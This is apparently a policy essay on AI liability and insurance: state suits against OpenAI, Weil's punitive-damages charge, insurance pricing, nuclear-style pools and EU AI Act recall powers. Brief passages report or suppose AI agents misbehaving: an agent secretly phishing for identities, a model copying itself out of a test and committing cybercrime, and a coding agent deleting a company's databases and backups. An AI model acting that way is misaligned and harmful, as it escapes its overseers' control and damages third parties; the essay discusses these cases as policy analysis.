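Chatbot-injury suits are the largest group of cases in which people blame a general-purpose model for physical harm. The Associated Press counted at least eight states suing OpenAI over ChatGPT by November 2026. Florida's suit combines almost every available claim. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance and consumer law, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The state's Attorney General also wants to make Altman personally liable. His fortune would add little to the compensation available after a catastrophe, but executives might run their companies more carefully if they could lose their own money.

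Character.ai's experience is less encouraging for victims. The company was valued at $1 billion in 2023 but filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Disney had agreed to pay $20 million to license some of Character.ai's intellectual property. In January, Character.ai and Google had agreed in principle to settle five families' cases, but F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, a German report that relies on Reuters, says the settlements were neither final nor paid when the company filed.

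Besides facing lawsuits, it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Disney's payment would cover less than three months of these losses. The families may still recover money from Google, because the bankruptcy does not automatically end claims against other defendants. But even without a catastrophe, the developer could not reliably pay for injuries to individuals.

### Weil's charge for uninsurable risk

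In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes a way to make developers pay for catastrophes that would bankrupt them. When conduct that could cause such a catastrophe causes a smaller harm, courts would also charge the developer for the risk of catastrophe through punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation. Most states allow punitive damages only for malicious, reckless or similarly bad conduct, so Weil wants courts or legislatures to drop that condition for AI cases that reveal an uninsurable risk. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

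Suppose a way of testing models carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, for which victims could collect nothing, and a 1-in-10 chance of causing $100 million of harm, which the developer could pay. The expected harm is $1 billion from the catastrophe and $10 million from the smaller accident, but under ordinary liability the developer expects to pay only the $10 million.

The required punitive award is qH/r, where q is the chance of the catastrophe, H is its cost and r is the chance of the smaller accident. Here it is $1bn divided by one tenth, or $10bn. The developer then has a 1-in-10 chance of paying $10.1bn, so its expected bill is $1.01bn, which equals the total harm it can expect to cause.

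A $300 million containment system that halves both risks would save the developer only $5 million under ordinary liability, so the developer wouldn't buy it. With the punitive award, it would save the developer $505 million. Society would save the same amount, so the developer would have the right incentive.

The award works less well for a precaution that halves only the smaller risk. If the punitive damages stay at $10bn, the developer again saves $505 million, although it has prevented only $5 million of expected harm and left the catastrophe just as likely. It might therefore spend far more than $5 million on avoiding the accidents that lead to lawsuits. To correct this, the court would have to raise the award to $20bn, because the smaller accident had become half as likely. Weil recognises the general problem and would make the award larger when precautions against the smaller harm would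 also reduce the larger one. Courts would need good evidence about how the two risks are related to apply that rule.

A jury would also need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. In this example, the right punitive award would be $100 million if the chance were 1 in 100,000, and $100 billion if it were 1 in 100. Experts' estimates differ by more than this factor of 1,000, so each side could find a respectable witness to support its preferred figure. Weil's charge would therefore require courts to settle the kind of dispute about unlikely disasters that liability was supposed to let the law avoid. An accident at least provides some new evidence, since investigators can examine how close it came to something worse.

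### Could a court award 100 times the damages?

A punitive award of $10 billion on top of $100 million in compensation would have a ratio of 100 to 1. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court rejected a ratio of 145 to 1 and said that few awards well above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. Punitive damages of nine times the compensation would be $900 million, or 9% of the intended $10 billion. The Court added that when compensation is substantial, the limit may be an equal amount of punitive damages, which here would be $100 million, or 1% of the intended amount.

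Weil's best reply is that the Court sometimes considers the harm a defendant's conduct could have caused as well as the harm it did cause. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld an award more than 500 times the actual damages, partly for this reason. $10bn looks modest compared with a potential loss of $1,000bn. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case, and explained that the relevant potential harm was harm to the claimant. If a court values a claimant's life at $10 million, a 1-in-1,000 chance of death comes to $10,000. Nearly all of Weil's charge is for danger to other people, so current doctrine is a serious obstacle to it.

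A legislature might avoid the ratio limit on punitive damages by creating a fine payable to the state. The Constitution forbids fines that are grossly disproportionate to the offence, but courts have not set a fixed multiple for them, and a statute would give companies fair notice. If the legislature could reliably estimate the expected harm of $1bn, however, it could instead charge each developer that amount before the test began. Collecting $10bn from the one developer in ten that has an accident is riskier for everyone, and makes sense mainly if the accident helps officials measure the danger.

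The developer must also be able to pay. A developer with $50bn in assets could survive four such judgments but not five. If the smaller accident had only a 1% chance, the award would be $100bn, more than the developer could pay even once. The method works for a company of this size only if accidents it can pay for are at least about 20 times as likely as the catastrophe. A start-up with $5bn would need them to be 200 times as likely.

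The charge cannot deal with human extinction in this way. At $10 million for each of eight billion lives, even a one-in-a-million chance would call for $800bn in each smaller case. The charge would also fail if the first accident caused extinction. Weil's proposal is best suited to harms that would bankrupt a developer but leave the courts working, and that come after smaller accidents.

### The European Union keeps one directive and drops another

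The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people bring negligence claims against companies. It would have let national courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise. Governments and members of the European Parliament made little progress on the proposal, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw it because it foresaw no agreement. It completed the withdrawal later that year. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each country's law.

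The new Product Liability Directive remains in place and applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, while American courts are still debating whether to do so. Victims must show that the product was defective and caused their damage, but they don't have to prove carelessness. Damage can include medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of personal data. A company can also be liable for a defect it introduces in a later update.

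The directive deals with the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside a complex system. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can benefit from a presumption, which the company may try to rebut. An injured user therefore doesn't need to explain which part of a model's training made it misbehave.

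The directive would still not help Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it. OpenAI could also argue that it had not yet put its research model on the market. If an AI agent stole someone's savings, that person's claim might fail too, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses. The directive also excludes free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for that product.

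A frontier developer can also defend itself by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. National governments may limit this defence under certain conditions. Where it remains, a developer might avoid paying for harm caused by the kind of hidden flaw that worries safety researchers most. A court could still reject the defence on the ground that the general danger was well known, even if nobody could have found the particular flaw.

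### Immunity for certified developers, or liability for more harms

Some American proposals would reduce liability for developers that accept outside checks. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball suggests that government authorise private organisations to set standards and certify developers that choose to join. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, is narrower. It would protect developers from certain claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided that the developers publish specified information about those systems.

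Ball's approach would give developers a known standard in place of a jury's later opinion about reasonable care. That addresses the legal uncertainty that Kolstad and colleagues identified, and experts could update the standard faster than a legislature could. It would also prevent juries in different states from setting different requirements. But the certifiers would depend on developers for business, so they might compete by requiring less of them. Government supervision could limit this if officials could tell a good standard from a weak one.

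Immunity also removes a developer's reason to do more than the certificate requires. For this reason, Van der Merwe and colleagues advise legislatures to be careful about granting it. Courts normally treat compliance with regulations as the least a company must do, and they can still find a compliant company careless for ignoring a precaution that other companies take.

Weil would extend liability instead. He helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases where an AI system does something wrongful but no person is legally at fault. In his example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it secretly steals people's identities through phishing emails. Under current law, the victims must identify a precaution the developer should have taken, which may be impossible. Under the bill, the original developer would be liable if the victims showed that the agent's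 conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could have foreseen it.

Many torts depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, and people disagree about whether an AI system can know or intend anything. SB 358 would let a court infer the mental state it would infer from similar human conduct, unless the developer rebutted the inference. In 2025, U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would class AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law.

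Weil's strongest argument is that dissatisfied customers can put pressure on a company by leaving it, but strangers, such as the victims of a phishing agent, can't. He also thinks that strict liability would avoid a confusing patchwork of state rules, because developers would have to pay for the harm they cause wherever it happened. This is only partly convincing, since states could still disagree about which injuries count, how much to award and when the user should pay instead. Strict liability would also deter some useful open models, as in the earlier example.

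Ball's bargain depends on developers facing substantial liability without it. If certification costs $50 million, a developer that expects to pay $20 million in misuse claims has little reason to join. If a law like SB 358 raised those expected claims to $200 million and certification removed them, the developer would have a strong reason to join. A legislature that wants voluntary certification may therefore need to strengthen liability first.

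Instead of full immunity, a certificate could create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a victim could rebut with evidence that the developer had ignored an alert or concealed a test result. Full immunity would weaken deterrence most for harms that a developer can afford to pay for and a victim can trace. It would weaken deterrence much less for the largest catastrophes, where the threat of damages is already weak, but only if the certifier's checks reduced the risk.

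## Insurance: putting a price on risk before harm occurs

A certifier collects its fee whether or not the developer it approves later causes harm. An insurer has to pay for the harm, so it has a stronger reason to examine the developer closely. Developers will buy substantial cover only if they expect courts to hold them liable. If they buy it, they pay for part of that expected liability through premiums, while they can still change their plans.

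Before selling a policy, the insurer asks about the developer's security, test results and past incidents, and may send its own engineers. It offers to pay claims up to a fixed limit in return for a yearly premium. It can attach conditions, such as keeping test environments off the internet, and require the developer to pay the first part of any loss. During the year it can inspect the developer, and afterwards it can raise the premium or refuse to renew. If the developer breaks the conditions, the insurer may refuse to pay a claim.

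Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout asks when insurers' checks outweigh it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up that did not fund the research.

### What goes into a premium

In its simplest form, a yearly premium is pL + cK, where p is the chance of a claim, L is what the insurer would pay, K is the capital it holds to cover a claim, and c is the return its investors want for putting that capital at risk.

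Suppose a developer wants $1bn of cover, and the insurer puts the chance of a full claim at 1% a year. The expected loss is $10m. If the insurer holds $500m of capital against the policy and its investors want 6%, that adds $30m, for a premium of $40m. Better containment that cut the chance to 0.2% would reduce the premium to $32m, so the developer would gain from buying it at any price below $8m a year. (All these figures are illustrative.)

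Now suppose the insurer knows only that the chance lies between 0.1% and 10%. The premium could then be anything from $31m to $130m. An insurer that gives equal weight to 0.1%, 1% and 10% faces an average chance of 3.7% and needs $67m. If it charges $40m, the premium for a 1% chance, and the true chance is 10%, it can expect to lose $60m a year before paying its investors anything. Competition makes this worse, because the developer will buy from whichever insurer has the lowest estimate.

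Insurers have dealt with this kind of uncertainty before. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected about one serious accident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one in every 20,000. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' estimate closer to the truth. The later record fits the government's estimate better. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island without another core meltdown, whereas the insurers' rate implied about ten, so either the plants became much safer or the insurers had overestimated the risk.

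### When insurers reduce risk and when they just pay

Trout argues that insurance can improve on liability only where something already makes companies careless, such as limited assets, overconfidence or a race for customers. The insurer also needs the means and the incentive to correct it.

His best example is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that covers the country's nuclear power stations. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge for those that do badly. It has few customers and each policy is large, so close inspection is worth the cost. It also has no rival that could wait for it to make a plant safer and then offer the owner a cheaper policy. Most of the other prominent successes involve mutuals, insurers owned by their policyholders, who keep the savings when accidents fall.

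Whether insurance reduces harm also depends on the kind of accident. In the studies Trout reviews, insurance tended to reduce harm from rare and severe pollution, such as oil spills, but sometimes increased harm from frequent minor pollution.

A liability insurer can save money by preventing harm, but also by making harm harder to prove. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging information, and that employment insurers mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits. Such an insurer might have told OpenAI not to publish its candid August report. Strict liability weakens this incentive because a company gains less by hiding carelessness. Under negligence, an insurer that covers a whole industry may prefer low safety standards, since courts judge each company partly by what the others do.

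Insurers have also withdrawn when a loss surprised them. Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5bn, and many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. During the Covid-19 pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had modelled epidemics, but insurers covering business interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily.

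Trout concludes that insurers price recognised risks fairly well, even with poor data, but do badly with risks nobody has thought of. Near-miss reports are therefore useful to insurers, because they can reveal a new kind of failure before anyone has to pay for it. Trout's paper partly anticipated the July attack on Hugging Face. Published seven months earlier, it describes a model that copies itself out of a test and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. He thinks insurers could do the most good with accidents of this kind, which are rare and severe and hurt people other than the developer's customers.

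### The cover developers can actually buy

OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Insurance Journal (2025). Another source put the figure much lower, but all the newspaper's sources agreed that it fell far short of the possible claims. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI had discussed putting investors' money into a captive, an insurer that covers only its owner. Anthropic was using its own money towards a $1.5 billion settlement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic later warned investors that insurers might lack both the money and the expertise to cover catastrophic incidents, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

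A few specialists have entered the market. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers AI model errors up to $50 million, and that Trout's employer and a British firm, Testudo, have links to the Lloyd's of London market. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, said the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that such cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

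Ordinary insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from the policies they sell to other businesses. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to approve exclusions in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its own, as aicentral reported in *The coverage gap*. In January 2026, the body that writes standard American policy wording issued optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them removes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury from general liability cover, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, though Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance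 Exposures* describes their use as limited so far.

Insurers worry most about one failure hitting many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a separate 1% chance a year of losing $1m. It expects to pay $10m a year and will almost never pay more than $20m. If all 1,000 rely on one model with a 1% chance a year of failing everywhere at once, the expected loss is still $10m, but the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $1bn. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the industry could absorb one $400m loss but not thousands of linked claims.

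A policy may also not cover losses caused by an AI agent. Insurers usually write cyber policies on the assumption that an intruder broke in. In April 2026, a coding agent used valid credentials to delete the software company PocketOS's databases and backups in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that such an event might not trigger a cyber policy. Penalties can also go uncovered, since California law forbids insurers to pay them in consumer-law suits brought by the Attorney General. No policy could therefore cover the penalties the state wants from OpenAI.

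Insurance might still discipline these companies' executives. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that an insurer could refuse to cover executives' personal liability because of a safety problem reported inside the company. That would give executives a reason to fix problems, but also to discourage staff from reporting them.

### Making cover compulsory

A legislature could require developers to buy insurance, but Trout thinks a badly designed requirement would achieve little. If it applied to many companies, set coverage limits of around $100 million and allowed exclusions, insurers would exclude catastrophes and wait for claims data on everything else. The largest developers would use captives (insurers they own), which don't assess the risk independently.

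Trout would require a few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes, including attacks on critical infrastructure and harm from biological or chemical weapons. The insurer would need a strong financial rating and could not be a captive, meaning an insurer owned by the companies it covers. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6% to 10% of the coverage limit each year. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which the leading developers could afford. But Trout expects that insurers would not supply much more than $500 million.

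Compulsory insurance works much like a licence, because a developer that nobody will insure cannot operate lawfully. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout argues that insurers might supervise developers better than government agencies currently can, because the agencies have fewer resources and no profits at stake. He accepts that insurers will struggle to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Insurers could still insist on basic precautions and charge more for larger operations, which would discourage developers from expanding too fast.

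The more serious weakness is that an insurer has no financial stake in losses above the policy limit. In the earlier example, a $2bn containment system cut the chance of a $1,000bn disaster from 1% to 0.2%, and a developer with $50bn in assets refused to buy it. Compulsory cover of $2bn would hardly change that decision. The system would reduce the insurer's expected loss from $20m to $4m, so the insurer could cut the premium by about $16m. It would rather charge the extra $16m than lose a customer by demanding a $2bn precaution. Trout answers that the safety measures needed probably change little once the possible damage is large enough, so whatever prevents a $2bn accident will also help prevent a much bigger one. The case for liability for smaller harms relies on the same assumption that precautions overlap.

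### Pools, bonds and the nuclear model

If insurers will not offer the cover, developers could form a mutual. Trout prefers this option because developers could lend it engineers and would have reason to watch one another. Failing that, the state could threaten to force insurers into a joint pool, or do so as a last resort. Either pool would be very small. Five developers each paying $160m a year would contribute $800m annually, so a single $2bn claim would use up two and a half years of premiums. The developers may also train their models in similar ways, in which case one accident could be a sign that others are coming.

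Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors buy the bond and receive interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The money is already set aside, so paying victims doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has used such bonds as cover for earthquakes, whose magnitude and location anyone can check. But bondholders don't inspect laboratories, and they could argue with developers for years over whether an AI system caused a disaster.

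The most developed model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed after electricity companies refused to build nuclear plants without affordable cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes its three layers. Commercial insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. However, the Act itself leaves Congress to decide, after an accident, how to compensate victims beyond the industry's liability cap.

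Critics call the cap a subsidy, because the public carries a risk that the plant's owner created. For AI, the size of the subsidy would depend on the developer's wealth. Suppose Congress capped liability at $20bn for a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1,000bn of harm. The developer's expected liability would be $20m. Without the cap, a developer with $50bn in assets would have an expected liability of $50m, so the cap would save it $30m. A developer rich enough to pay the whole $1,000bn would have an expected liability of $1bn, so the cap would save it $980m.

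*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that a government can get something in return for committing to a backstop in advance, and reports that the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest net sum. But a promise to pay for a disaster has a cost even in years without one. The industry's layer of the nuclear scheme is also flawed because operators pay into it only after an accident. Trout notes that operators did not regulate one another effectively until after Three Mile Island. An AI version should therefore collect premiums in advance.

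In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government charge developers for its backstop according to their risk. An accurate charge would remove the subsidy, but officials setting it would face the same factor-of-100 problem as private insurers. A cap would also meet political resistance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that AI companies should not get a "liability exemption", though he was not discussing an insurance scheme (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

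### A loss that nobody could claim for

Insurance moves money from people who escaped a loss to people who suffered one, so it works only if people in both groups survive and the insurer can still pay. According to Trout, American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion to absorb unexpected losses, and he doubts any single company has more than $20 billion of cover. A disaster costing several trillion dollars could bankrupt much of the industry and leave unrelated claims unpaid as well.

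An insurer that cared only about money would add nothing to the premium for the risk of human extinction, however likely it thought extinction was. In the formula, L is the amount the insurer would pay, and after extinction it would pay nothing. The insurer would also have no financial reason to demand a precaution that prevented only extinction. Someone who holds the one-try view therefore cannot rely on insurers to refuse cover to the most dangerous model.

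Trout agrees that private insurers cannot cover existential risk. He suggests that the government could still charge developers a premium for it, which would work as a tax on dangerous development and could fund safety research. At the earlier value of $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would justify a charge of $80bn a year. If officials could only place that chance somewhere between one in ten million and one in 100,000, the right charge could be anywhere from $8bn to $800bn. The richest developers could probably pay the lower amount, but the higher one would amount to a ban.

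## Checks before and after release in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a 2024 law, binds any company selling AI in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power under the Act to order a developer to take a dangerous model off the market. Companies that sell AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring or policing, will have to show that it meets a list of requirements before they sell it. But developers of the most capable general-purpose models can release a model without anyone's approval, though they have continuing duties to assess and reduce risk.

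### Before a high-risk system goes on sale

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including hiring, education, critical infrastructure and border control. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, falls under hiring. AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, can also be high-risk.

The company starts with risk management, which requires it to identify foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from predictable misuse, then reduce them and test the result against measures it chose in advance. That would include checking whether this software marks women down for career breaks. The company must also examine its training data for bias, make the software keep logs, let a human supervise it, and achieve suitable levels of accuracy and security. It has to complete the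 technical documentation before the sale and keep it for ten years.

The next step is conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets all these requirements. If it does, the company signs a declaration of conformity and becomes legally responsible for that claim. It then adds the CE marking, which also appears on products such as toys and kettles, and registers the system in an EU database. The company doesn't have to wait for an official to reply to the registration.

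Uuk (2026) explains in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that certain users of Annex III systems will have to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights before using them, and send the results to a national authority. The newsletter is published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules.

### When an outside body must check

Most sellers will assess their own systems, and no outsider has to read the documentation before the sale. The European Commission's *Article 43*, part of its online guide to the Act, prescribes "internal control" for seven of the eight areas in Annex III. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The company verifies its own quality management system, compares its documentation with the legal requirements, and confirms that it designed the system as documented.

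The exception is biometrics, such as facial recognition. A seller of biometric systems may need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority acts as the notified body. A seller that needs a certificate can't release the system without one, so for these systems the Act comes very close to licensing.

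The seller can avoid the outside check by fully applying harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the Commission has officially recognised. At present it probably can't do so. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the Commission has recently recognised the first one, but that standard covers only quality management, not the accuracy or data requirements that a biometric system must also meet. The outside check is therefore compulsory until the missing standards exist. Making it optional after that is sensible if the standards are good, because a company needs less judgement to check its product against a clear test.

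AI in a medical device follows the existing approval procedure for medical devices, which often already involves a notified body. A company that substantially modifies any high-risk system has to repeat the assessment, but if the system continues to learn after sale, changes that the company planned and documented at the start are exempt. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas after considering how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies.

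None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties were due to start. Stand-alone systems such as the hiring software now have until 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that high-risk systems inside regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The delays are 16 months for stand-alone systems and a year for those inside products.

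The Omnibus also took machinery out of the full high-risk regime. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law instead. A company that sells its system before the deadline is generally exempt from the high-risk duties unless it later significantly changes the design, so it has a reason to launch early.

### Duties for the most capable models

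Frontier developers come under Articles 51 to 55, which cover general-purpose models with systemic risk. A systemic risk arises from the abilities of the most advanced models, could significantly affect the EU, and can spread through the many products that other companies build on those models. According to Help Net Security, the Commission's examples include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks.

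The Act presumes that a model presents systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would reach that in under 12 days, for about $5.6 million. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can disagree. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users. This partly addresses Newsom's complaint about SB 1047 that small models can be dangerous too.

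A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will do so. Since developers plan their computing in advance, officials could hear about a model before training finishes, and perhaps months before release. California's SB 53 doesn't require this notice.

Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including red-teaming. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

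### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing or mitigation is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives much more detail. A developer that doesn't sign the Code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories. Meta declined to sign it when it came out.

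The Code requires a safety framework, as SB 53 does, but sets stricter requirements for its contents. For each systemic risk, the developer must define measurable levels of danger and explain which it would accept. It must then decide whether the risk from its model is acceptable, leaving a margin for error. If it is not, the developer must not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. These requirements make it harder for a developer to rely on a promise to "take appropriate measures", though it still chooses the levels and is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

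The framework must be ready at least two weeks before release, and the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, must receive it within five working days. The developer also writes a model report describing the model, the tests, the safeguards and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office should get this report by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can send a shorter version at release and the full report up to 15 working days later, so officials might not see all the test evidence until the public has been using the model for three weeks.

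Even if the report arrives early, the AI Office doesn't have to approve it, and the developer doesn't have to wait to release the model. The report still gives officials much more information than SB 1047's statement of compliance would have, and it is due earlier.

### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from any developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The developer may have to give access to the model, including its source code.

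Article 93 then lets the Commission request that a developer comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses such a request. It can require new safeguards only after its own evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern". A recall need only be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission might be able to act faster in an emergency. A developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but it stays in force in the meantime unless a judge suspends it.

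Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For the company in the earlier example, with $20bn in annual revenue, 3% would be $600m, about what it would lose by delaying its new model for seven months. SB 53's maximum penalty would be less than the company would lose from a one-day delay.

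So far, the Commission appears only to have requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and went to developers including some of the most advanced. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

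The Commission then became more forceful in public. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recalls, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission was also building secure environments to test models itself, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported. On 9 October, it called a special meeting of its panel of independent scientists to discuss loss-of-control incidents and whether models can still be monitored, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation.

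The AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 6 November, it sent both companies further questions about the summer's incidents: how many there had been, which ones affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since (DN, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

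Several news outlets have called this an investigation. The word is probably premature if it means a formal procedure, since Virkkunen still described investigations as a possible next step in November. By early December, the Commission had not announced any model evaluation, order to a developer or fine under these rules. On 2 December, it sent requests to Apple, Google and Meta about apps that create fake nude images, but it did so under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

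### Does the Act apply during testing?

The incidents that prompted these questions happened during tests, and the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers therefore think the Commission has no power over these incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the rules would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face.

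That interpretation would let the Commission act after an escape, but it is a poor basis for preventing one, because the developer would have no duty under the Act to contain the model until containment had failed. Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, since it covers systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. OpenAI could reply, at least for its unreleased research model, that Article 55 applies only to models that are, or will be, on the EU market.

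It is also unclear whether the Act's duties cover models that a company uses only internally. A recital (an introductory passage that guides interpretation) suggests that they don't, as long as the internal processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that used an unreleased model only to speed up its own research would probably rely on this recital. The Commission could argue that research on the next commercial model is essential to the company's products, but no court has ruled on this.

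Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 grants the power to evaluate and does not limit it to models already on sale, but the exclusion for testing gives a developer grounds to refuse. Even if the Commission won that dispute, it could choose whether to evaluate a model before release, whereas a licensing authority would be required to.

### Can a recall power do the work of a licence?

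A recall power gives officials some of the information and control that a licence would. They know about the model in advance, receive the developer's safety evidence around release, and can take the model off the market if the evidence is bad. A developer that expects this has reason to settle any doubts with the AI Office before release. If companies routinely did so, the Act could create an informal approval process.

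The main difference is that a licensing system keeps a model off the market until it has a licence, while the AI Act lets a model stay on the market until the Commission acts, and the Commission has to justify its decision. In a doubtful case like Claude Opus 4, the AI Office would need grounds for disagreeing with the developer's judgement.

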